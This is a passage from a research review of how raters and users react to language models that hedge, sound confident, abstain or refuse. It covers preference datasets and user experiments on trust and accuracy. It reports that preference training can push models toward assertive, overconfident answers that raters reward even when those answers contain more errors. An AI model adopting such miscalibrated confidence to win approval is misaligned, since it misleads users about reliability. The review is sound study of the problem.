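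A separate feature, for answers that avoid sexual descriptions or roleplay, carried a 14-point penalty, which didn't change when the researchers left out pairs containing an explicit refusal. So some voters wanted the content itself, in addition to disliking refusals. Abstention differs from refusal, and the filter against factual questions would have removed many of the prompts that call for abstaining. In the closest Arena feature, answers claiming that the model could generate images lost 3 points when the rival admitted it couldn't. That small difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that voters punish a model for admitting what it can't do.

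Movva and colleagues also showed that a developer can correct for the refusal penalty. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other abilities didn't decline.

Zhou and colleagues suggested that swapping labels might also reduce overconfidence, but cautioned that it could introduce new biases. Swapping would be harder to do well for hedged answers than for refusals. Anyone reading a toxic request can see that a refusal should have won, but deciding whether a hedged answer should have won requires knowing how sure the model was, or at least whether the rival answer was wrong. Swapping the labels on every pair that a hedged answer lost would teach a model to hedge on everything.

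### Confidence and doubt in three datasets

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare pairs of answers on a fixed list of 40 traits. For each trait, the judge picked the answer that showed it more or marked the trait as not applicable. The researchers then compared the judge's picks with the raters' choices.

Their main measure, called strength, combines how often the picks match the choices with how often the trait distinguishes the two answers:

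strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance.

Agreement is the share of matches among pairs where the trait applies, and relevance is the share of all pairs where it applies. On Arena, the judge named one answer as more confident in 43% of pairs. Raters preferred that answer about 62% of the time, which makes the first factor about 0.23. Multiplying that by the relevance, 0.43, gives a strength of 0.10. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trait was irrelevant or raters were indifferent to it.

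A trait can therefore have a low strength despite a clear preference if it applies to few pairs. The table gives the strength of four traits and, in brackets, how often the answer with more of the trait won when the trait applied. The percentages are approximations calculated from the published agreement scores.

| The answer that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | +0.10 (62%) | +0.06 (65%) | +0.10 (61%) |
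| acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | +0.01 (53%) | −0.01 (48%) |
| is more verbose | +0.16 (58%) | +0.34 (68%) | +0.26 (64%) |
| is more concise | −0.09 (40%) | −0.29 (28%) | −0.23 (36%) |

The Arena figures come from 10,000 English conversations between June and August 2024. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts rated each of the 10,000 pairs. Raters in all three datasets leaned towards the more confident answer, but only Arena's voters leaned clearly against the one that acknowledged more doubt. Raters can evidently like confidence without penalizing expressed uncertainty, perhaps because an answer can be firm on some points and still acknowledge the limits of what is known.

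The two methods agree closely for Arena. The 21-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found for noncommittal framing corresponds to winning about 40% of the time, close to the 41% that Findeis and colleagues found. The methods seem to conflict for PRISM, where Movva and colleagues found a 10-point penalty for uncertainty and Findeis and colleagues found almost none. Different definitions may explain this. Movva and colleagues' feature describes uncertainty in place of an answer, while Findeis and colleagues' trait also covers responses that admit some doubt but still answer. If that is the reason, PRISM's raters mostly objected to the missing answer.

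Raters may have preferred confident answers partly for their other traits. The judge tended to call the same answers more confident, more factually correct, more verbose and richer in examples, and raters favoured all of these traits. Findeis and colleagues measured one trait at a time, without holding the others constant, so some confident answers may have won because they were better.

People also find confidence hard to label. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten of the traits. When both thought confidence distinguished the answers, they agreed on which was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. The ten traits didn't include acknowledging uncertainty, so nobody checked the label behind the −0.05 for Arena in this way.

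The choice of judge also affects the results. A separate test compared the tone of several models with that of GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.1 Chat scored −0.12 for confident statements, meaning it sounded less confident than GPT-4o. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, it scored +0.44, meaning it sounded more confident. Since results can vary this much between judges, a strength of 0.10 in the preference data deserves some caution.

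### Short answers

An unsure model might shorten its answer, for example by giving the year of an obscure battle but not the commanders or casualty figures. Raters seem to dislike short answers at least as much as hedged ones. In MultiPref, the more concise answer won only 28% of the time, while the answer that acknowledged more uncertainty won slightly more than half the time. In PRISM, the figures were 36% and 48%, and on Arena the two rates were about equal.

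Experts prefer longer answers less strongly than non-experts do, but they still prefer them. In MultiPref, the strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert raters, compared with 0.37 in both samples of non-experts.

Raters probably don't prefer answers just because they are longer. Movva and colleagues held word count constant and found that some kinds of brief answer still did badly. In PKU-SafeRLHF, brief replies without explanation or guidance lost 28 points, and in PRISM, replies that consisted only of "yes" lost 32. But concise and direct advice gained 31 points on Reddit, and terse responses gained 5 on Arena. This suggests that, at a given length, raters can favor directness but penalize missing substance. That is a problem for a model that leaves out substance when it shortens its answers because it is unsure.

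A short answer fares worse if another model fills in the commanders and casualty figures with plausible inventions, because a rater who can't check them sees a thorough answer next to a thin one. Adding "I don't have reliable casualty figures" would at least explain the gap, and might be penalized less than leaving the figures out without comment. None of these analyses compared the two approaches.

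Zhou and colleagues also didn't adjust for length, which makes their comparison harder to interpret. Longer texts have more room for hedges, so if raters prefer longer texts, hedged ones should have had an advantage. They lost anyway, so the penalty at equal length could be larger than 9%. But if many of the hedges were in short replies that avoided the question, brevity would account for some of the loss. Reward models also have a length bias, so comparisons that use them as judges have the same problem.

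*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the clearest examples of brevity and hedging occurring together. A user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model wrote 356 words on factors to consider, and the other wrote 53 words saying it depends on the person. If a rater picks the long answer, the vote doesn't show whether the short one lost for being short or noncommittal.

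The raters disagreed in this case, which is why the example appears in the study. Zhang and colleagues found meaningful disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia. They examined samples of the disputed pairs and judged that length was a cause of the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. So although raters prefer longer answers on average, a good number of them want the short one.

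Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed greatly in verbosity but barely in hedging. In April 2025, Meta released one version to the public, while an experimental version competed on Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered and compared the responses. The Arena version was more verbose in almost every pair, with a strength of 0.97, and far more enthusiastic, but the difference in acknowledging uncertainty was only −0.03. If Meta adapted the Arena version to please voters, it made the model chattier while hardly changing how often it expressed uncertainty.

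### Whether the doubt was justified

None of these analyses separated out the questions a model was likely to get wrong, where a confidence-matched style would hedge. An overall win rate or average reward could therefore show a penalty for hedging even if hedges gain votes on those questions.

The answers in a pair also usually make different claims, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were wrong. In a count of hedges, this would look like a dislike of hedging. Conversely, the strongest models may hedge more carefully and also write better answers, which would hide some of the penalty. Movva and colleagues point out that their features correlate with choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can still learn from a feature that isn't causal, so training could discourage hedges just because they tend to accompany bad answers.

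### Whether the choices are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether recorded choices reflect preferences. Decades of survey research have found that people give answers even when they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, so changing the wording or order can change the result. Even consistent raters may be judging different things, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

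Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all preference data is meaningless. Raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The problem is with value-laden or ambiguous comparisons, and with content that gives people little reason to prefer anything. They include routine factual answers in that last group. The choice between "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" could well be such a case, because a rater who neither knows the capital nor needs to know it has little to go on except the tone.

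Their own evidence concerns a different kind of judgment. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it wouldn't average out. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The figure for hedging may be different, but researchers could measure it by showing raters the same pair of hedged and plain answers twice, weeks apart, with the order reversed the second time.

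The result would matter more for users' satisfaction than for training. Suppose half of all raters choose at random between a hedged and a plain answer, while the other half pick the plain one 70% of the time. The dataset then shows a 60% preference for plain answers. A reward model learns that 60% preference regardless of which raters produced it, and preference training can amplify it until the model sounds assertive in nearly every answer. But a developer who kept the hedges would disappoint far fewer than 60% of people, because half of the raters had no preference.

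## Experiments on ratings of quality, competence and satisfaction

Experimenters can avoid some of the ambiguity of preference data by setting the tone of answers themselves, or by making a system abstain on chosen questions, and then collecting ratings. But it is hard to change how a model sounds without changing what it says. The ratings also depend on whether people judge a single answer or the whole system.

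### Assertive prompts and quality ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to change the tone of five models, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things. One instruction was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more were to use simpler or more complex language, and the baseline outputs had no such instruction.

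Three separate groups of crowdworkers produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. The cautious instruction produced the worst-rated outputs, while the assertive instruction led to slightly higher quality scores.

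The 0.68 correlation probably overstates how much raters like an assertive tone. The third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, under the heading "Persuasiveness". A persuasive product description is almost by definition a good one, so the question's wording accounts for some of the correlation.

Hosking and colleagues also point out that the effect could run the other way, with good answers sounding more assertive to people. The later experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives this some support. Participants rated how confident an AI system was in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated correct answers 9.5 points higher than false ones, although models had written both in the same format of two short sentences. Perceived confidence correlated with satisfaction at about 0.64 for correct answers and 0.51 for false ones. These figures are not far from 0.68, even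 though the experiment did not manipulate tone.

The cautious instruction changed the models' tone and also led to more refusals. Crowdworkers marked 24% of the cautious outputs as refusing a reasonable request, compared with 3.5% of the baseline outputs. In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered quality scores more than any of the nine other types of error they examined. Some of the apparent dislike of doubt could therefore be due to these refusals.

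To deal with this, the researchers left out every output marked as a refusal when they compared error rates. They also published the unfiltered results and report that their conclusions didn't change significantly. They describe the exclusion only for that comparison, not for the 0.68 correlation.

Even with refusals left out, the remaining answers can differ in content as well as tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B gave a recipe at baseline. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater should mark that answer down whatever its tone. The experiment measured the effect of a model acting as if it were ignorant, which is likely to lower ratings more than adding "I think" to an otherwise unchanged answer.

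### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the outputs for errors themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers found. This comparison gives the more important finding for preference training. The last column below divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers'.

| Instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers | Ratio |
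|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which contained the most, even though their instructions told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers also underestimated how often outputs misrepresented the request, and the gap was again widest for assertive outputs (2.6% reported, against 19.3%).

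These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier model of a rater who can't check everything. In that model, a noticed error lowers the rating by 3 points in a plain answer and 1 point in a hedged one, and the hedge itself lowers it by 0.3 points. If the baseline outputs stand in for plain answers and the cautious ones for hedged answers, an error lowers the rating by an average of 0.21 × 3 = 0.63 points in a plain answer and 0.57 × 1 = 0.57 points in a hedged one. The raters' extra suspicion of cautious text cancels almost all the benefit of the smaller penalty. Hedging reduces the loss by only 0.06 points per error, which is less than the 0.3 points lost for the hedge itself, so it would always lower the average rating.

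The ratio isn't a true detection rate, though, because crowdworkers may have marked errors that weren't there. They reported more errors in cautious outputs than in baseline ones, even though the researchers found fewer. In the earlier experiment, crowdworkers also gave lower factuality ratings to outputs that a model had written for a different prompt, though a summary of the wrong article can still be true. A poor first impression seems to have lowered their ratings of factuality, and a cautious tone may have had the same effect.

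The sample is also small. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five conditions, or about 60 for each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to fewer than ten outputs. The crowd's rates are based on many more outputs and follow the same order when the outputs are grouped by perceived assertiveness.

Hosking and colleagues also found that when crowdworkers checked for specific errors before rating quality, their scores matched those errors more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the influence of tone by asking raters to look for errors first, although this makes ratings slower and more expensive. The researchers paid twice as much for each pair of outputs when people had to check for errors.

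### Plain answers between hedges and boosters

An experiment reported by Xu, Song and Lee in 2025 came closer to isolating the effect of wording. With help from a language model, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players work out which words a clue refers to. The researchers varied how much uncertainty the model expressed, from phrases such as "I'm sure that" to phrases such as "It could be". Trust, satisfaction and performance in the game were highest when the model expressed a medium level of uncertainty, regardless of how accurate it was.

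Later papers describe this result in ways that are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues explain that their medium level was plain text, so the plain answer did better than both the hedges and the boosters. Tao and colleagues cite the result, together with another experiment, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy, which makes it sound like a success for hedging.

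Zhou and colleagues found the same order in preference data, where plain texts beat both hedged and boosted ones. Together, the two results suggest that people dislike remarks about certainty or uncertainty, and that training a model to sound more certain than a plain answer would also make users less satisfied.

Xu and colleagues compared levels of uncertainty with each other, so their result doesn't settle how players would rate a confidence-matched style. A hedge that appears only on the model's weakest suggestions might be more welcome than one that appears throughout. In interviews or written comments, players noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy that the ratings didn't fully capture. The researchers recommend balanced wording, and putting accuracy first when the task is difficult or the model is weak.

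Hedges can also lower trust in the source. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in a fictional search engine. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025) ("Dual effects of uncertainty expression in human–computer interaction"), 547 people talked with a language model about a controversial scientific issue. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in both the information and its source. People also saw more risk and less benefit in the issue.

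Those same people had conversations with more turns. The Chinese researchers take this as a sign that uncertainty made people want to find out more. It could equally mean that the first answer didn't give them what they needed, so they kept asking. A developer would have seen message counts rise while trust fell, and neither figure alone would show whether people were better off.

### How people rate an abstention

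Hedging may lower satisfaction slightly, but abstaining lowers it a lot. Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred false answers to abstentions, and their experiment shows how large the difference is and what can reduce it. The participants, all in the United States, clicked a button and watched a prewritten answer appear as if the system were typing it. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

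The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. For one group, the system never abstained. For the other four, it abstained on two or four of the 18 questions, with or without giving a reason. When it gave no reason, it replied, "I'm unable to answer that question." When it gave one, it said either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

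| System | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions | Average over all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstained | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Abstained twice, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Abstained twice, no reasons | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Abstained four times, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |
| Abstained four times, no reasons | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |

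The last three averages are calculated from the other columns. An abstention without a reason scored about 1.8 points below a false answer, more than twice the gap between a false answer and a correct one. An abstention with a reason still scored over a point below a false answer, even when abstentions were rare. A model that maximized these ratings would never abstain, even when it was certain to be wrong.

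Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when the system abstained twice, but by only 0.18 when it abstained four times, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can make up for occasional abstentions but not frequent ones. Repetition may also have reduced the gain, because there were only two stock reasons and people who saw four abstentions read each reason twice. A reason specific to the question, such as "the sources disagree about when the battle ended", might remain effective over more abstentions.

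When abstentions came without reasons, their number made no difference to how people rated each one (1.23 and 1.24). But the lowest possible score was 1, so these ratings could hardly have been lower. Average satisfaction over a whole session still fell with each abstention. The researchers tested this for the mildest case, two abstentions with reasons, and found that average satisfaction was 0.16 points lower than with no abstentions. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

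Several features of the experiment probably made abstentions look worse than they would if used carefully. The questions covered familiar topics, such as what happens if you swallow gum and whether brown sugar is healthier than white. The researchers left out obscure topics, where "I don't know" is easiest to accept. They also rotated the abstentions across questions, so the system seemed to abstain at random. Finally, they asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer", even though an abstention doesn't contain an answer.

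Other experiments also found that wording can make refusals more acceptable, but not as acceptable as compliance. Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief refusals without a justification more frustrating and less useful than more informative ones. They also cite Zheng and colleagues, who found that people liked refusals better with an explanation but still preferred a system that did what they asked.

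Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment never saw a hedged guess. Of the missing comparisons, this one would be the most useful to developers, because a model that isn't sure about brown sugar can say so and still give its best answer. The ratings suggest that people highly value getting a specific answer, so a hedged guess has a good chance of being rated above an abstention. It is harder to predict how it would compare with a plainly stated falsehood.

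### Ratings of the system as a whole

People who were annoyed by the abstentions didn't think much worse of the system. At the end of the session, participants rated it on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the system that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.28, which rules out a large drop in ratings from abstaining but not a modest one.

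Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people found a system that withheld its uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction. Sounding confident may matter less to people's ratings of the system than to their satisfaction. Participants' average rating of the AI's confidence correlated at 0.38 with their average satisfaction, but at only 0.12 with their rating of the system.

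Participants didn't give the system's other answers more credit when it abstained on some questions, either. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as discernment. But half of the definite answers were false in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16, or 7 of 14), so participants were right not to give the abstaining systems' answers more credit.

A fairer test would have the system abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it abstained on four such questions, 9 of its other 14 answers would be correct, or 64%. People might give such a system more credit, especially if they could check some of the answers. Participants did recognize false answers to some extent. The group without abstentions rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 and false ones at 3.06.

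How participants rated the systems also depended on their need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. A short questionnaire measured this with items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the mean), the system that never abstained scored 0.41 points higher than the others. Among those with a low need, it scored 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

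People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. So the users most likely to be put off by abstentions may also benefit most from them. Surprisingly, they didn't rate individual abstentions lower than other people did. Their dislike showed in their view of the system and in their opinions of AI refusals in general, most of which were more negative than other people's.

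A person can think a system is honest for admitting it doesn't know an answer, but less competent for not knowing it. The 13 items couldn't separate these judgments, because people who rated the system highly on one item tended to rate it highly on all of them. When asked about AI systems in general, participants were on average neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03 out of 5), even though they had rated false answers far above abstentions a few minutes earlier.

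Participants also seem to have agreed that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information (average 4.12). Nahar and colleagues label that item as reverse-coded, so the average could mean that participants disagreed, but strong disagreement with this statement would be odd. If they did agree, people approve of AIs refusing rather than risking a false answer, but dislike getting a refusal themselves. A developer would then get very different results from a survey about AI honesty than from satisfaction ratings of each answer.

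### When people learn whether the answer was right

Participants in the experiments so far rated answers without learning which were correct. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) collected ratings before and after telling participants whether the answer was correct. They surveyed 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The screenshot showed a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or a question about the dose of a blood pressure drug, with either a correct or an incorrect answer.

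Most screenshots also included an indicator. Some showed the chatbot's confidence as a high or low label, a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed icons for the sources, either alone or with a sentence in the answer. In the low-confidence version, that sentence was a hedge. For the snake plant, the chatbot warned that few sources gave the same instructions and suggested double-checking them.

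The wrong answers contained clear errors. One recommended watering the snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Yet people rated the accuracy of incorrect answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the 3.78 for correct ones. The researchers assigned the confidence indicators without regard to whether the answers were correct. Among people who saw an indicator, high confidence led to an accuracy rating of 3.77 and low confidence to 3.62, about the same difference as between correct and incorrect answers.

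Both effects are small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The written hedge's effect on perceived accuracy did not differ from that of the labels and percentages. A low-confidence signal had no detectable effect on whether people felt they had enough information to judge the answer, although it is meant to provide that information.

The type of indicator mattered little. Percentages produced the lowest initial trust, though the differences from the best-rated indicators were again small. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, by contrast, people were happy with advisers who gave a percentage chance of an outcome such as a baseball win. One likely reason for the difference is that a percentage under a chatbot's answer describes the chatbot rather than an event, and people don't know what it means.

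In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard several interpretations of "confidence". Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer and the user didn't need to check it again, which would make "85% confident" a guarantee.

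The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average among those who had seen a confidence indicator with a correct answer, and fell by 1.42 among those who had seen one with an incorrect answer. The difference in trust between correct and incorrect answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation before the reveal to 1.9 standard deviations afterwards. Differences between types of indicator were no longer detectable in either trust or overall impression of the chatbot.

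Trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points), counting correct and incorrect answers together. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly because it breaks the expectation that the indicator created. They recommend that chatbots err on the side of conservative indicators.

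Some of the larger fall in trust may reflect the loss of the more favourable ratings that high confidence had initially produced, so people did not necessarily end up with less trust. The 0.15-point difference between the two falls is about the same size as the initial advantage in perceived accuracy, although trust is a separate scale. A very small interaction between confidence and correctness also hints at some extra penalty for confident errors.

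The interviewees had expected to react much more strongly. They considered low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while one said that high confidence in a wrong answer would make them "very mad" and probably put them off AI altogether. In the experiment, most of the drop in ratings came from the answer being wrong, and high confidence added little to it. However, the participants had seen only one answer and had no reason to rely on it. People who had acted on a wrong answer, for example by taking the wrong dose, might react differently.

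In a survey of 1,000 American AI users from the same research, about 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for entertainment and games. But asking the AI how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked an answer, below looking elsewhere online and reading the chatbot's sources.

### Single answers, whole systems and feedback

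Doubt lowers ratings most when people judge one answer at a time and get an expression of doubt instead of an answer. When the answer is still given, a low-confidence signal slightly lowers perceived accuracy and trust, and first-person hedges can lower confidence in the source. People rated the whole system, including its competence and usefulness, about the same whether or not it abstained on up to 22% of questions. When people get feedback on whether answers were correct, it has a far larger effect than any of these signals.

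Preference data comes from the judgments that are least favourable to hedging. A rater usually votes on a single answer before finding out whether it was right. The vote therefore reflects the penalty for hedging, but not the 1.42-point loss of trust after people learn that an answer was wrong. Developers could capture more of that loss by asking users to rate an answer again after acting on it.

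Expressing doubt was also less useful in these experiments than it would be in a good product. Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence equally with right and wrong answers, and Nahar and colleagues' system abstained regardless of whether it could have answered correctly. In both cases, participants had to put up with the doubt but got no useful information from it. A confidence-matched style would hedge mostly on answers that turn out to be wrong, so users who get feedback would have a reason to value the hedges.

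## Experiments on whether hedged answers help people decide

Ratings don't measure whether hedging stops people from relying on wrong answers, which is its main purpose. To test this, researchers have let people either accept an AI's answer or look elsewhere, then counted how often they chose well.

### Plain answers read as confident ones

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine working with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…". The city was hidden, so they had to judge by the wording whether to rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

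People relied on boosted answers 89% of the time, plain answers 86% and hedged answers just under 10%. They evidently took a plain answer as a sign that Marvin was sure. A model that never hedges will therefore sound confident about everything, even if it never uses a booster. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and give plain answers only when they are confident.

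Phrases stronger than a hedge but weaker than a booster were less useful, because some people relied on them and others didn't. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used the same task in several languages, with openings such as "It is most likely…". In each language, people relied more on strong expressions of certainty than on moderate or weak ones.

The drop from nearly 90% to under 10% probably overstates the effect of hedging in ordinary use. Marvin gave no reasons or sources, and promising to look something up later took people no effort. Hedges have a much smaller effect when people see a full answer.

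### Trust and accuracy in the same experiment

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of hedging. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real Copilot in Bing responses, and four of the eight were wrong.

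For one group, the search engine never hedged. For the other two, it hedged a random half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like…"). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
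| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Final answer agreed with the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 points, but they made people less confident in the system's answers and less keen to use it. They barely changed how trustworthy people found it. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures, so their 4-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

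People's explanations for the hedges may account for some of the difference. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. A developer might use impersonal wording to protect a product's appeal, but users might then take the warning less seriously.

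### Why randomly placed hedges helped

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy probably rose because people could do better by searching the internet themselves. The AI search engine was right only half the time, while people without it got 74% of the questions right, mostly through their own searches, so anything that made people rely less on the AI was likely to help. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

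Hedges also seem to have made people warier of the system in general, which may explain most of the gain in accuracy. The first-person group got 75.7% of questions right when the answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separated the questions that the system got right from those it got wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If the system has a probability p of being right, a hedge changes accuracy by

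8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

points on average. That is above zero when p is below about 74%. At the experiment's 50%, the average gain is 2.7 points per hedged answer.

The same calculation gives a different result for a more accurate system that gets 90% of answers right. Hedging at random would lower accuracy by about 1.9 points per hedged answer, because most of the hedges would discourage people from accepting something true. Hedging only the wrong answers would still raise accuracy by 8.4 points per hedged answer. These figures are rough, and people might react differently to hedges from a system they knew to be reliable. Even so, current models answer many everyday questions correctly, so a developer can't count on randomly placed hedges to help.

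Well-placed hedges also might not fully undo the harm from a wrong answer, which still steers people toward the wrong choice. On the questions that the system got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw a first-person hedge.

### Learning what a hedge means

In a second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues let people learn from experience. Players went through 50 questions with Marvin, this time seeing its full answers, and found out after each decision how they had done. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players who always relied on it or always looked things up would score zero, and they had to use the wording of its answers to do better.

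In one version, Marvin used boosters on right answers and hedges on wrong ones throughout. Players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of boosted answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Players were unlikely to know the answers already, because the researchers had chosen some of the hardest capitals on a trivia site.

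In the other two versions, Marvin misused its markers five times during the first 20 rounds and then used them correctly for the remaining 30:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more damage at first, but players recovered completely once the markers became reliable. After the overconfident errors, they hadn't recovered by the end of the game. They also relied on hedged answers slightly more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the comparison setting, even though every hedged answer in this version was wrong. Overconfidence on some answers can therefore make a model's hedges less useful.

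Each version had only 25 players, and their pay didn't depend on their scores. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying, which probably raised the accuracy figures. The lasting effect of overconfidence is plausible, but a larger study could easily find a larger or smaller effect.

The 97% figure also depends on a hedge always meaning that the answer was wrong, as it did in the matched version. No real model can provide that signal. If a model hedges at 60% confidence, most of its hedged answers will be right, so users will need much longer to learn what its hedges mean. They may also never find out which answers were wrong.

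The scoring also deducted nothing for checking. As on a benchmark with a 1-point penalty for errors, relying on an answer was the better choice when it was more than 50% likely to be right. If checking had lost half a point, the threshold would have been 25%. How doubtful an answer must be before someone should check it therefore depends on the effort of checking and the harm from being wrong. Someone could reasonably ignore a mild hedge when settling a bet about capitals, but should check another source when choosing a medicine.

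### Longer explanations and matched wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated internal confidence on the exam questions from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. For trivia, they used the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked about its own answer.

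The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The explanations therefore left out most of the useful information about errors that the internal confidence contained. The researchers found no evidence that people who thought they knew a subject well were better at spotting errors in it.

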